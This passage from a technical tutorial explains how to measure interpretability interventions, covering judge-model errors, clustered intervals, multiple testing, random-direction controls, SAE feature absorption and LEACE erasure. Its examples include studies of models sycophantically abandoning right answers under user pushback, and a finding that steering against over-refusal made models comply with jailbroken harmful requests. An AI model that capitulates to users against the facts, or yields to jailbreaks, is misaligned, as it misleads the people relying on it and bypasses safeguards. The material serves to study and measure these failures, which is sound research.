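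According to a judge model, Qwen switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 42% of cases and Llama in 43%. Searching the second reply for the right answer gave rates 18 points lower for Qwen and 24 points lower for Llama. The search misses switches in replies such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", which still contain the right answer, "Mars".

The program that read the judge's verdicts also had a bug at first. It searched for the word "CORRECT", which is part of "INCORRECT", so it counted every wrong answer as right. Aamir and Bin Adil noticed the bug because a very small model appeared to have answered all the trivia questions correctly.

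A judge can make two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both from a sample of answers that people have labelled and then correcting the measured accuracy:

true accuracy ≈ (measured accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

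The effect of the judge's errors on R depends on the kind of error. If the judge marks a tenth of the right answers to open questions as wrong both before and after the edit, both scores shrink by the same factor and R stays the same. If it accepts some wrong answers, the edited model appears to have kept knowledge that it lost, and R comes out too low.

A judge that treats the two models differently is a larger danger. Suppose that in cell 1 of the invented chess example, the judge accepts 95% of the original model's right answers but only half of the edited model's, because the edited model surrounds them with hesitant text. The true scores would then be 0.74 for the original model and 0.14 for the edited one, and R would be 0.81 instead of 0.90.

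In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that a judge's quality can differ between two unedited models. Fiedler measured quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. When Fiedler applied the same correction to both models, the better model could come out as clearly worse. People should therefore label a sample of answers from both the edited model and the original.

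The correction adds uncertainty, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two conditions separately and obtained an interval for their difference from −0.146 to +0.197, too wide to tell which was higher. Asking the same judge again adds little information, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same model carried as much information as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

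### Wordings of one fact count as a cluster

Each cell of the invented chess example has 300 prompts, but they test only 60 facts. A model that knows which piece can jump over others will probably answer all five wordings of that question correctly, so the fifth answer adds little to the first four. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. They measure the similarity within it by the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. With m prompts per cluster, the variance of the average grows by a factor known as the design effect:

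design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.6 in the chess example, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4. The 300 prompts then carry as much information as 300 / 3.4 ≈ 88 independent ones, and the interval around an average is √3.4 ≈ 1.8 times as wide as it would be without clustering. Using ten wordings of each fact instead of five would raise the effective number only from 88 to 94, while doubling the number of facts would raise it to 176. It is therefore better to add new facts than new wordings, though extra wordings still help show whether the intervention depends on the wording.

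Corrections of this size are common. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recalculated the standard errors of several tests to account for clustering. The clustered standard error was 1.9 times the usual one for a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages, and three times the usual one for a reading test with many questions per passage. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models mention, 2,400 answers to repeated prompts gave only as much information as 407 independent answers would.

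Standard errors adjusted for clustering also need enough clusters. *GYROval* (2026) cites a minimum of about 50, below which the standard errors tend to be too small. The 60 facts in each chess cell meet this minimum. If only 15 of the Swahili facts passed the baseline check, the researcher could not rely on the adjustment there.

### Intervals for R

The researcher can now estimate how precise R is. The standard error of an accuracy p is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the effective number of prompts. For cell 1 of the chess example, this gives about 0.049 before the edit and 0.027 after it. If the two scores vary independently, the standard error of R is approximately

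SE(R) ≈ √(SE_after² + (1 − R)² × SE_before²) / (before − chance).

In cell 1, the standard error is √(0.027² + 0.1² × 0.049²) / 0.70 ≈ 0.039. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, from 0.82 to 0.98. The same steps produce the other intervals in the table.

The interval for cell 2 is more than twice as wide as for cell 1, although both cells have the same number of prompts. This is partly because cell 2 has a lower baseline, so the same error in the scores changes R more. In cell 4, the interval runs from −0.15 to 0.35. It includes zero, so we can't tell whether the ablation had any effect there, but the data don't fit well with it having removed half the knowledge.

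Treating the two scores as independent is cautious because it tends to overstate the error in their difference. Both models answer the same questions, so a sample with many easy facts tends to raise both scores, and part of the error cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Miller therefore recommends analysing the difference question by question.

A bootstrap is the simplest method for a ratio such as R. The researcher draws 60 facts at random from the original 60, allowing repeats, and keeps each fact's five wordings and both models' answers together. They compute R for this sample, repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The Python library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole clusters in this way. For an average over several cells, the researcher should keep all versions of a fact together, including its translations.

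When the edited model gives no right answers, the standard error formula returns zero, as if the true rate were known exactly. Statisticians instead use the rule of three, which says that after no successes in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 3/n. For 60 facts, this bound is 5%, so with a baseline of 0.70, R could be as low as 0.93.

Whether 5% is good enough depends on the topic. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a 1% failure rate at the same confidence level takes 299 independent prompts without a failure. Kaur also notes that the bound applies only to the kind of prompt tested.

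### Testing many cells

Testing more cells raises the chance that at least one shows an effect by luck. If an intervention does nothing and a researcher runs independent tests on six cells at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%.

Holm's procedure keeps the chance of at least one false positive across the six tests to at most 5%. It sorts the p-values, which measure how surprising each result would be if there were no effect, and compares the smallest with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, which suits a search through many tests.

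Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this second method in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They ablated SAE features that respond to a single word and tested whether the model then became less likely to write that word. The effect was significant in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. If they limited false positives to the usual 5% of significant results, about nine of the 178 could be false.

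The result can depend on which tests the researcher corrects together. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of a sycophancy benchmark, reports a finding that holds when the correction covers only the main tests but not when it covers every comparison in the paper. Choosing the group of tests before seeing the data prevents the researcher from picking whichever group gives the more favourable answer. No correction is needed for the claim that the intervention works in *every* listed cell, because each cell has to pass on its own, so adding cells makes a false success less likely.

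In the study of capitulation, a striking pattern in the pilot was only noise and disappeared with four times as much data. In the pilot, which had 50 questions, Qwen sometimes withdrew a right answer without giving another. All five cases occurred when the user claimed that everyone else disagreed, and none occurred in the 72 conversations with the other three objections. The difference was highly significant and seemed easy to explain, because the script for that objection ended by asking the model to double-check.

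Plain doubt worked best on Qwen, which gave in to it 50% of the time, while the emotional appeal worked best on Llama, which gave in to it 52% of the time. In each model, the gap between these two objections remained significant after correction for six comparisons. Anyone testing an intervention against capitulation should therefore measure each objection separately and repeat the test on each model.

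### Comparing with random features and directions

Almost any change to a model's activations disturbs it a little, so part of R may be unrelated to the chosen features. To check this in the invented chess example, the researcher can ablate the same number of randomly chosen features. These should be about as active on the chess prompts as the original features, because ablating inactive features wouldn't disturb the model. If the random ablation gives an R of 0.40 in cell 1, nearly half of the original effect could come from general disruption.

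Suslik and colleagues ran a similar control for their own erasure method, which edits the starting vectors of a few tokens related to the topic. The controls replaced the same vectors with an average vector or added noise to them. On the smaller of their two models, accuracy on four-option questions about the erased topics was 49% with their method and 62–63% with the controls. On open questions, it was 25% with their method and 30–31% with the controls. The controls did nearly as well as the method on open questions, so testing only those would have made the method look less distinctive than it is.

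Two interventions that use the same number of features, or vectors of the same length, can disturb the model by very different amounts. Researchers therefore also match interventions on overall strength, often measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and edited models' next-token probabilities. The divergence is 0 when the probabilities are identical and increases as they differ more.

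*Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) weakened an intervention on a chosen group of features until its KL divergence matched that of an intervention on a random group. On the 25 of 34 inputs where matching succeeded, the chosen group still moved the target score more, by an average of 0.73 compared with 0.10 for the random group. However, the comparison used only one random group, and at this low strength neither group changed the output enough to meet the paper's criterion for success.

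In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) examined what a comparison with random directions can establish. They steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy with a vector computed in the usual way, as the difference between two averages, from 128 pairs of examples. The vector added 4.23 to a score for preferring the truthful option. They compared it with 960 other directions, each scaled to cause about the same KL divergence on neutral prompts.

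A third of these directions were completely random. None matched the real vector, though on average they produced 26.5% of its effect. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly always almost perpendicular to any given vector, so we learn little from this control about directions that are partly similar. To cover these, Luo and colleagues drew some of the other directions from the main axes along which the activations vary, and made the rest by randomly reversing the difference within each pair of examples before averaging. The table groups all 960 directions by their cosine with the steering vector, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a perpendicular one and −1 for the opposite one.

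| Average cosine with the steering vector | Average effect, as a share of the steering vector's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

A direction with a cosine of only 0.30 to the vector produced nearly three-quarters of the vector's effect. If the vector has a larger effect than the random directions, this shows that it works better than nearly perpendicular directions of the same strength, but not that it is the only direction that works or that it represents the concept it is named after.

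Reversing the pairs at random gives a stricter control, but the result can be hard to interpret. Four of those 320 directions had a larger effect than the real vector, so the vector failed this test at the 1% level set in advance. All four had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with the real vector, so they pointed in largely the same direction. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the cosines along with the result. They calculated the cosines only after seeing the test result, and the table covers one behaviour at one layer of one model.

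### Positive controls and data kept for the verdict

A low R can mean that the intervention missed the knowledge or that something is wrong with the experiment. A positive control, a case in which the effect should certainly appear, helps tell these apart. In the invented chess example, the researcher could ablate every feature that is active on the question, which should bring the score down to chance. If the model still scores above chance on the four-option questions, the code may be applying the ablation at the wrong layer or to only part of the prompt. Luo and colleagues used steering from English into French as their positive control. This steering passed their full set of tests in both models they tried, so another vector's failure could not be due to the tests being impossible to pass.

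Testing an intervention on the data used to choose it makes it look better than it is. Aamir and Bin Adil also looked for a direction in the activations that separates cases where a model is about to give in from cases where it will stand firm. They measured the separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of giving in lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen case of standing firm. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless direction and 1 for a perfect one. Before the main test, they decided that a direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 to be worth using.

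| Data | AUROC on the data used to find the direction | AUROC on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, pilot with 13 questions | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Qwen, full sample | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Llama, full sample | 0.71 | 0.55 |

Aamir and Bin Adil held out whole questions, because conversations about the same question share most of their text and would otherwise leak information into the test. They also repeated the analysis with randomly shuffled labels. Llama's 0.55 was within the range that the shuffled labels produced, and Qwen's 0.58 was barely above it. As a positive control, they used the same procedure to find a direction that separates prompts with and without an objection. That direction scored 1.000 in both models, which shows that the procedure could find a strong direction when there was one.

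They did not steer the models. Their result applies only to two small models and the activations just before the second answer, so a usable direction may exist in larger models or elsewhere in the network.

Choosing settings creates the same problem. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tried many layers and strengths for each steering vector and reported the best score. This is reasonable for comparing the potential of vectors built in different ways, which was their purpose, but the best score overstates what a vector will do on new prompts.

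In the invented chess example, suppose 20 settings all have a true R of 0.60 in cell 2, where the standard error is about 0.095. If their errors were independent, the highest measured R among the 20 would average about 0.78, a bias of about 0.18. Settings tested on the same prompts tend to share errors, which makes the bias smaller.

This is another reason to keep the tuning questions separate from the test questions. Suslik and colleagues split their 100 questions per topic in half to do this. A later section discusses what happens when all the tuning questions have the same format.

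### Damage outside the target

The researcher also has to check what else the intervention changed. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three levels of damage. The broadest is damage to general abilities, such as fluency and arithmetic. The second is damage to behaviour closely related to the target, and the third is damage to that behaviour on unusual or hostile prompts.

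Goyal and Daumé tested steering methods meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The methods worked, and the models largely kept their general abilities and still refused plainly harmful requests. But when a jailbreak was placed before the harmful requests, the steered models complied much more often than the original models. Side effects, like the intended effect, can therefore depend on the form of the prompt, so the prompts used to look for them should also vary in form.

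For sycophancy, the most useful check is to repeat each question with a user who is right. Luo and colleagues did this for 64 facts in two models, scoring the answers in two ways. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering made the model favour the truth more when the user was wrong, so all four would have looked like successes if only those cases had been tested. In three of them, steering also made the model favour the truth less when the user was right, which suggests that the vector had made the model more inclined to contradict the user in general.

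## Feature ablation: cases of a concept that the chosen features miss

Feature ablation does nothing where the chosen features are inactive, so how much of a behaviour it can cover depends on the features' recall, which is the share of the concept's cases on which at least one chosen feature is active. Precision is the share of a feature's active cases that belong to the concept. A researcher who labels a feature from the texts that activate it most strongly may notice low precision, because some of the texts won't fit the label. They can't detect low recall this way, because those texts include no cases on which the feature is inactive.

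### How a specific feature takes over a general one

Chanin and colleagues found a systematic cause of low recall, which they call feature absorption. It can arise when one concept implies another. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so an SAE with separate features for "short" and "starts with S" would need both to be active for this word. Because training penalises active features, the SAE can instead learn a "short" feature that also carries the direction for "starts with S", leaving the general feature inactive for this word.

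Their proof uses two perpendicular directions of length one, f₁ for the general concept and f₂ for the specific one. The activation is f₁ + f₂ for "short" and f₁ for other words with S. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

- The encoder measures the general feature along f₁ − δf₂ and the specific feature along f₂.
- The decoder writes f₁ for the general feature and f₂ + δf₁ for the specific one.

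On "short", the general feature then has strength 1 − δ and the specific feature has strength 1. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂,

which is exact for every δ. The sparsity penalty adds up the strengths, which come to 2 − δ on "short" and 1 on other words with S. Its average over the training data is

P(both concepts) × (2 − δ) + P(general concept only).

This falls as δ rises and is lowest at δ = 1, where the general feature does not activate on "short". Reconstruction is equally good at every value of δ, so nothing in training offsets the decrease.

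The same algebra gives the result of an ablation. Setting the general feature to zero on "short" leaves

h′ = f₁ + f₂ − (1 − δ)f₁ = f₂ + δf₁,

so a share δ of the general concept survives. Under full absorption the activation doesn't change at all, while on every other word with S the ablation removes the concept completely. Ablating the specific feature instead would take out part or all of the letter along with the word.

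Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by training small SAEs on artificial activations built from four known directions. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered each of them. When one direction (the specific concept) occurred only together with another (the general concept), the general feature stopped responding wherever the specific concept was present. Absorption was only partial when the data were noisier. When the strength of the general concept varied somewhat at random, its feature still responded when both concepts were present at full strength, but at only 0.22 of its usual level. When the specific concept appeared on its own 5% of the time, the general feature's response dropped to 0.67 of its usual level. Ablating the general feature would remove roughly a fifth of the general concept in the first case and two-thirds in the second.

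They then looked for absorption in Google's Gemma-2-2B. Each prompt contained a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and the model had to give the first letter of another word. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the letter from the whole activation. One feature in layer 3 looked like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.81. The feature was active on most of these words but inactive on "short", which the model could spell and the probe classified correctly.

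A feature for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with the probe as the general feature's, but on this word it was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Ablating it reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than ablating any other feature. To check that the S component was responsible, Chanin and colleagues removed it from the feature's direction and repeated the ablation, and the effect disappeared.

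### How often absorption explains a silent feature

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues first identify the main features for a letter. They then collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of these features, and estimate the effect of ablating each of the other features. A word counts as a case of absorption if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's direction and its effect is clearly larger than the second-largest. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

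They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in SAEs with many features and few active at a time. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out words where several features jointly represent the letter and words where the main feature is weakly active. It also fails after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to the position where it will write the answer, so ablating features at the word itself has little effect.

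*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests run on more than 200 SAEs, extended the measure to partial absorption, to cases shared by several features, and to all layers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) adopted its two thresholds in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. The feature that takes over must have a cosine of at least 0.025 with the probe's direction and supply at least 40% of the activation's component along that direction.

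Zhang and colleagues applied this criterion to 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. Half were Top-K SAEs, which keep only the K highest-scoring features on each token, and half were ReLU SAEs, which keep every feature with a positive score. The absorption rate was 22–32% in Top-K SAEs with about 65,000 features and 20 to 40 active per token. It was at most 2.4% in Top-K SAEs with 160 or more active per token, and at most 7.8% in ReLU SAEs. The risk therefore depends heavily on which SAE the researcher uses.

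For each letter, Zhang and colleagues took the smallest feature that was active on at least 70% of the letter's tokens and examined the tokens it missed. Absorption accounted for only 19% of these overall, but for 50–71% in the larger Top-K SAEs with up to 80 active features. Many of the other missed tokens were not English. Among Indonesian verbs whose first letter the probe could still identify but the main features missed, they found absorption in 1 of 84 verbs beginning with *ber-* and 6 of 243 with the prefix *meN-*. They attribute the remaining misses to the model representing the first letter of these words only weakly.

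Some sparse ReLU SAEs had no real feature for certain letters. The best candidates were active on 9% to 70% of a letter's tokens, and no other feature covered the rest.

These causes affect an ablation differently. Under absorption, another feature still carries the concept at full strength, so the model can keep using it. If the model represents the concept weakly, there may be little to remove, and a baseline run will often show that the unedited model also does badly on those prompts. If the SAE has no suitable feature, the information must be spread over many features or sit in the error term ε, which the ablation does not remove.

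Real cases of absorption are also less tidy than the "short" example. In one SAE, the feature for S missed 682 tokens, and a single feature for the letters "st" absorbed 306 of them. That feature responds to "stasis" but also to "RestController", so it doesn't represent a special case of starting with S. Zhang and colleagues found 7,067 absorbing features in total, and about half of the tokens that activated them did not start with the letter in question. The proof by Chanin and colleagues assumes that the general concept is present whenever the specific one is, but in practice absorption seems to require only that the two overlap.

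This makes absorption hard to repair by ablating more features. In the SAE with 65,000 features and 40 active at a time, a letter had about 79 absorbing features, of which 26 accounted for half the absorbed tokens. Many of them represented ordinary words and their translations, such as "home", *hogar* and *hjem*. Ablating them all to remove a letter would damage the model's handling of those words.

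### Splitting

Features can also divide a concept between them without missing any cases. In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small SAE has two or more in a larger one. "Mathematics" may become "algebra" and "geometry". Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". They detect splits by training a probe on the best feature, then on the best two, and so on. If an additional feature raises the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03, they count it as part of a split.

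Both problems leave an ablation incomplete, but splitting is easier to find and repair. The missing feature has a recognisable meaning, and adding it to the ablated set covers the missed cases. Splits may also match the strata of a test set. If a researcher ablated only the lowercase feature, the ablation would fail on every prompt with a capital L, and a cell for capitalised prompts would show this.

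Absorption tends to leave exceptions scattered across a cell. In the invented example of removing chess knowledge, suppose that a feature for chess players does not activate on Bobby Fischer because the SAE has a separate feature for him. After the ablation, the model would still answer all five wordings of the question about Fischer correctly, but this is only one fact in 60 and would lower the cell's removal score by less than 0.02. The researcher can find such cases by listing the facts that the edited model still gets right in every wording.

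### Sampling by concept and reporting recall

If a researcher tests an ablation only on prompts that strongly activate the chosen features, the ablation can affect the model on every prompt in the test. It may then appear to cover the whole concept, even if the features have low recall.

The remedy is to select prompts by whether they belong to the concept, before looking at any activations. A test set built from subtypes, formats and languages already does this. The researcher then runs the unedited model and counts, in each cell, the prompts on which at least one chosen feature is active at a token where the ablation applies. If the ablation continues while the model writes its answer, those tokens include the ones in the answer.

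The check needs only labelled prompts and recorded activations. Zhang and colleagues also measured absorption this way, by counting the tokens on which a more specific feature was active and the main features were not. Across Top-K SAEs, the results correlated at 0.975 with those of the probe-based method.

The table shows recall alongside the removal scores from the invented chess example. It omits the two cells where the unedited model performed too poorly for removal to be tested.

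| Cell (invented example) | Recall | Removal score R |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rules, open, English | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 2. Rules, open, Swahili | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 3. Rules, four options, English | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 4. Rules, four options, Swahili | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| 5. People, open, English | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 7. People, four options, English | 0.98 | 0.25 |

In cell 2, the features are inactive on a third of the prompts, so the ablation can't remove anything there. If the unedited model does equally well on both groups of prompts, R on the remaining two-thirds is 0.60 / 0.67 ≈ 0.90, the same as in English. This inactivity would then explain the whole difference between the two languages. In cell 3, the features are active on almost every prompt and the model still picks the right option after the ablation, so it must be using something that the ablation leaves intact.

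High recall is necessary for coverage but doesn't guarantee it. A feature may be active on the word "chess" but not on the token from which the model retrieves the answer. For this reason, Chanin and colleagues recorded activations at the word whose first letter the model had to give.

Prompts on which none of the chosen features activate can also be used to test the code. If the ablation keeps the SAE's error term and the model always picks its most probable next token, its answers to these prompts should be identical with and without the ablation. A difference points to a mistake, such as replacing the activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction.

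Setting features to zero is also a stricter test of completeness than pushing them to extreme values. Karvonen and colleagues point out that steering a few important features can alter a behaviour even when many others also represent the concept, whereas zeroing removes the concept's influence completely only if the set includes all the features that represent it. In one of their tests, a classifier meant to recognise professions has also learned to rely on gender. They ablate increasingly large sets of the features most relevant to gender, from 5 to 500, and measure how much the classifier improves at recognising professions. Comparing the results across set sizes shows whether a larger set would close a gap or the effect has levelled off.

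### Features found on one dataset or one wording

Low recall can also come from the search for features. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for features in Gemma 2 that show whether a question is answerable. They searched in the standard way, choosing the features that best separated 2,000 answerable and unanswerable questions from SQuAD, a collection of text passages with questions about them. They then tested these features on four other datasets:

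- short passages with questions in the style of SQuAD
- yes/no questions about a passage
- equations that sometimes contain an undefined variable
- questions about the age of a person who may or may not be famous

On SQuAD, the best single features were right about 80% of the time, compared with about 90% for a probe on the whole activation. On the other datasets, the results varied widely. In layer 31, a few features did as well as the probe on the short passages, and several did well on the equations, but they did badly on the yes/no questions. In layer 20, the SAE contained good features for the yes/no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but the search on SQuAD had not selected them.

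Combining several of the selected features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it did no better than the best single feature. Searching for features on the yes/no questions instead gave worse results. Heindrich and colleagues suggest that this was partly because that dataset's unanswerable questions were made by pairing questions with the wrong passages, which produces only one subtype of unanswerable question.

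The probes also transferred unevenly and did badly on the questions about celebrities, so the difficulty isn't specific to SAEs. Heindrich and colleagues measured how well features classify questions, but did not ablate any. A feature that is equally active on both answer types is a poor candidate for an ablation meant to change how the model treats them. A researcher can reduce the risk of missing cases by searching for features on several subtypes and keeping others as reserved cells.

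Small changes in wording also affect which features are active. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 50 versions of a prompt, each with one word replaced by a synonym. They compared the most active features before and after the change, using five combinations of model and SAE. On average, 66–73% of the features stayed in the most active group.

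Li and colleagues also followed individual features, including the five with the highest activation on each original prompt. None of these five switched off in any of the five combinations, so the turnover seems to occur mainly among weaker features. An ablation that relies on a few strongly active features may well still work after one word changes, while one that relies on many weak features could remove a different part of the activation each time. The prompts were short, mostly under 30 words or word pieces. Rewriting or translating a whole sentence is a larger change than changing one word. Karne's comparison of feature labels across languages and scripts found many more gaps in Serbian than in reworded English.

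### Ablations that held across languages and new prompts

In some studies, the ablation did affect inputs that differed in language or content. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, studied grammatical concepts such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages. For each concept and language, they trained a classifier on activations from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and found the 32 SAE features that most influenced its output. Two languages shared up to about 21 of their 32 features, an overlap of 50% by the measure Karne used. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

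They then ablated every feature that was influential in at least two languages, and the classifiers' average accuracy fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Ablating only the quarter of these features that were influential in the most languages lowered accuracy to 64%. So a fairly small shared set carried most of the information the classifiers used, even though over 90% of Llama 3's training text was English.

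Brinkmann and colleagues searched for features in all 23 languages, which helps explain this result. None of the languages was a reserved cell, so their experiment shows that features with wide coverage exist, but not that a search in English alone would have found them. They also measured the effect on classifiers, not on the model's own writing. In a separate translation experiment, they could often turn a masculine pronoun into a feminine one, or present tense into past, by changing a single feature. But some features with a strong effect on the classifiers had little effect on the text.

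In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on new prompts. They asked it to explain, for example, how to calculate probabilities, while steering it towards an unrelated topic such as body positions. The model usually drifted off topic, but in 3.8% of responses it interrupted itself with a phrase such as "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then gave a better answer.

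To find features involved in this self-correction, they paired 38 prompts with their own answers and with answers to other prompts, and selected 26 features that responded differently to the two kinds of pair. Ablating these features lowered the rate of successful self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%, a reduction of 27%. The share of responses with more than one attempt fell by 25%. Ablating random features did not reduce this share, and the quality of the first attempt stayed about the same, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

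These results came from the same 38 prompts that McKenzie and colleagues had used to find the features. On held-out prompts, the model corrected itself successfully in 5.0% of responses, and the ablation reduced self-correction by 30–45%. The effect therefore did not depend on the original prompts. The original estimate is too imprecise to show that the ablation worked better on the new ones. With about 4,900 responses in each condition, the original 27% reduction has a 95% interval of roughly 10–42%, and the interval is wider if responses to the same prompt tend to be alike.

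More than half of the self-correction remained in every test. The ablation has a similar effect on old and new prompts, but it would not meet a coverage threshold of, say, 0.8 on either.

### Ablating a feature and rewriting the text

An ablation removes a feature from the model's activations. A researcher can instead leave the model unchanged and rewrite the input text so that it no longer contains what the feature's label describes. If the label is right and the feature represents the whole concept, the two changes should affect the output in similar ways.

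Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. Their detectors use SAE features from Gemma-2-2B as inputs to a simple classifier that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Each feature has a label, such as "the word 'thorough'". For each feature, they calculated how much zeroing it changes the classifier's score. They then gave the label to another language model, told it to rewrite the text to remove only that feature, and measured how much the score changed. They used 1,000 academic peer reviews and 1,000 texts from many different sources, with half of each set written by people.

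| | Peer reviews | Texts from many sources |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the two effects | 0.69–0.81 | 0.36–0.62 |
| Features for which both effects had the same sign | 89–99% | 60–81% |
| Shift in other features, relative to the targeted one | 11–44% | 32–88% |

The ranges cover three versions of the detector, each both with all features and with only those whose labels predicted their activations well. The last row gives the average shift in the other features divided by the shift in the feature that the rewriting was meant to remove.

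On peer reviews, ablation and rewriting mostly agreed on which features mattered and in which direction. On the mixed texts, they pushed the score in opposite directions for up to 40% of features. One likely reason is that rewriting often changed much else besides the targeted feature, and in the worst case the other features shifted almost as much. Also, many of the strongest features for peer reviews were single words or punctuation marks, which are easy to remove without changing the rest of the text.

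Incorrect labels are another possible reason. Dugan and colleagues checked some labels informally and found that about half described more than the feature responds to. They give the example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If all the sample texts contain "Hello Tom", the label will probably be "Tom", and a rewriter will remove every mention of the name. Limiting the detectors to features with accurate labels raised the correlation in all six comparisons, though the agreement in sign fell in two of them.

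Zeroing an input to this simple classifier removes only that feature's contribution, whereas rewriting the text changes every feature that responds to the removed words, including any that have absorbed part of the concept. If rewriting has a much larger effect than zeroing the chosen features, the concept may be reaching the output through features outside that set. Before drawing that conclusion, the researcher should check how much the rewrite changed unrelated features, and compare the result with a rewrite of similar length that keeps the concept.

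## Linear concept erasure: what the guarantee covers

Unlike feature ablation, linear concept erasure doesn't require a search for features. The researcher collects activations, labels each one with a value of the concept, such as whether a biography describes a man or a woman, and computes an edit that makes the label hard to predict from the activations. They check the edit by training a probe on the edited activations. One method comes with a proof that linear probes will fail, but the proof applies only to the data as a whole, so a linear probe can still predict the label within every subtype.

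### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel et al., 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the label, then projects the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors to which the classifier gives a score of zero. This deletes everything the classifier used, which is one direction when there are two classes. Other directions may carry the same information, so INLP repeats both steps on the projected activations until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common class.

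The first test used GloVe word vectors, which represent each word by a fixed list of numbers. Before erasure, a linear classifier separated male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. Ten rounds of INLP lowered its accuracy to 54.4%, while deleting ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", lowered it only to 80.7%. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, about the 50% expected by chance, but a small neural network trained on the same vectors still reached 85.0%. The removal score is therefore about 1 for the linear classifier and 0.30 for the network. A support vector machine, also nonlinear, scored at chance, so a researcher who tried only that classifier would have missed the remaining information.

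Ravfogel and colleagues also noticed the problem with subtypes. A classifier may fail to predict gender across a whole set of biographies but still predict it among the nurses alone. So when they applied INLP to biographies, they trained each round's classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession.

### The LEACE guarantee

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived a formula that replaces the repeated rounds with a single step. The name stands for least-squares concept erasure. Let X be the activation and Z the label. They prove that the following statements are equivalent:

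- No linear predictor b + AX has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss.
- The average of X is the same in every class.
- Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with every class of Z.

Convex losses include squared error and cross-entropy, which logistic regression minimises. The proof that equal averages are enough uses Jensen's inequality: under a convex loss, replacing a set of predictions by their average never increases the expected loss. Applied within each class, this gives

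E[loss(b + AX, Z)] ≥ E[loss(b + A·E[X|Z], Z)].

If all classes have the same average, then E[X|Z] = E[X], and the right-hand side is the loss of a constant prediction, so no linear predictor can do better than the best constant. The covariance condition follows because the covariance of a coordinate with a class equals that class's share times the difference between the class average and the overall average.

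Many edits meet this condition, including setting every activation to zero. LEACE is the one that moves the activations least, in mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − E[X]).

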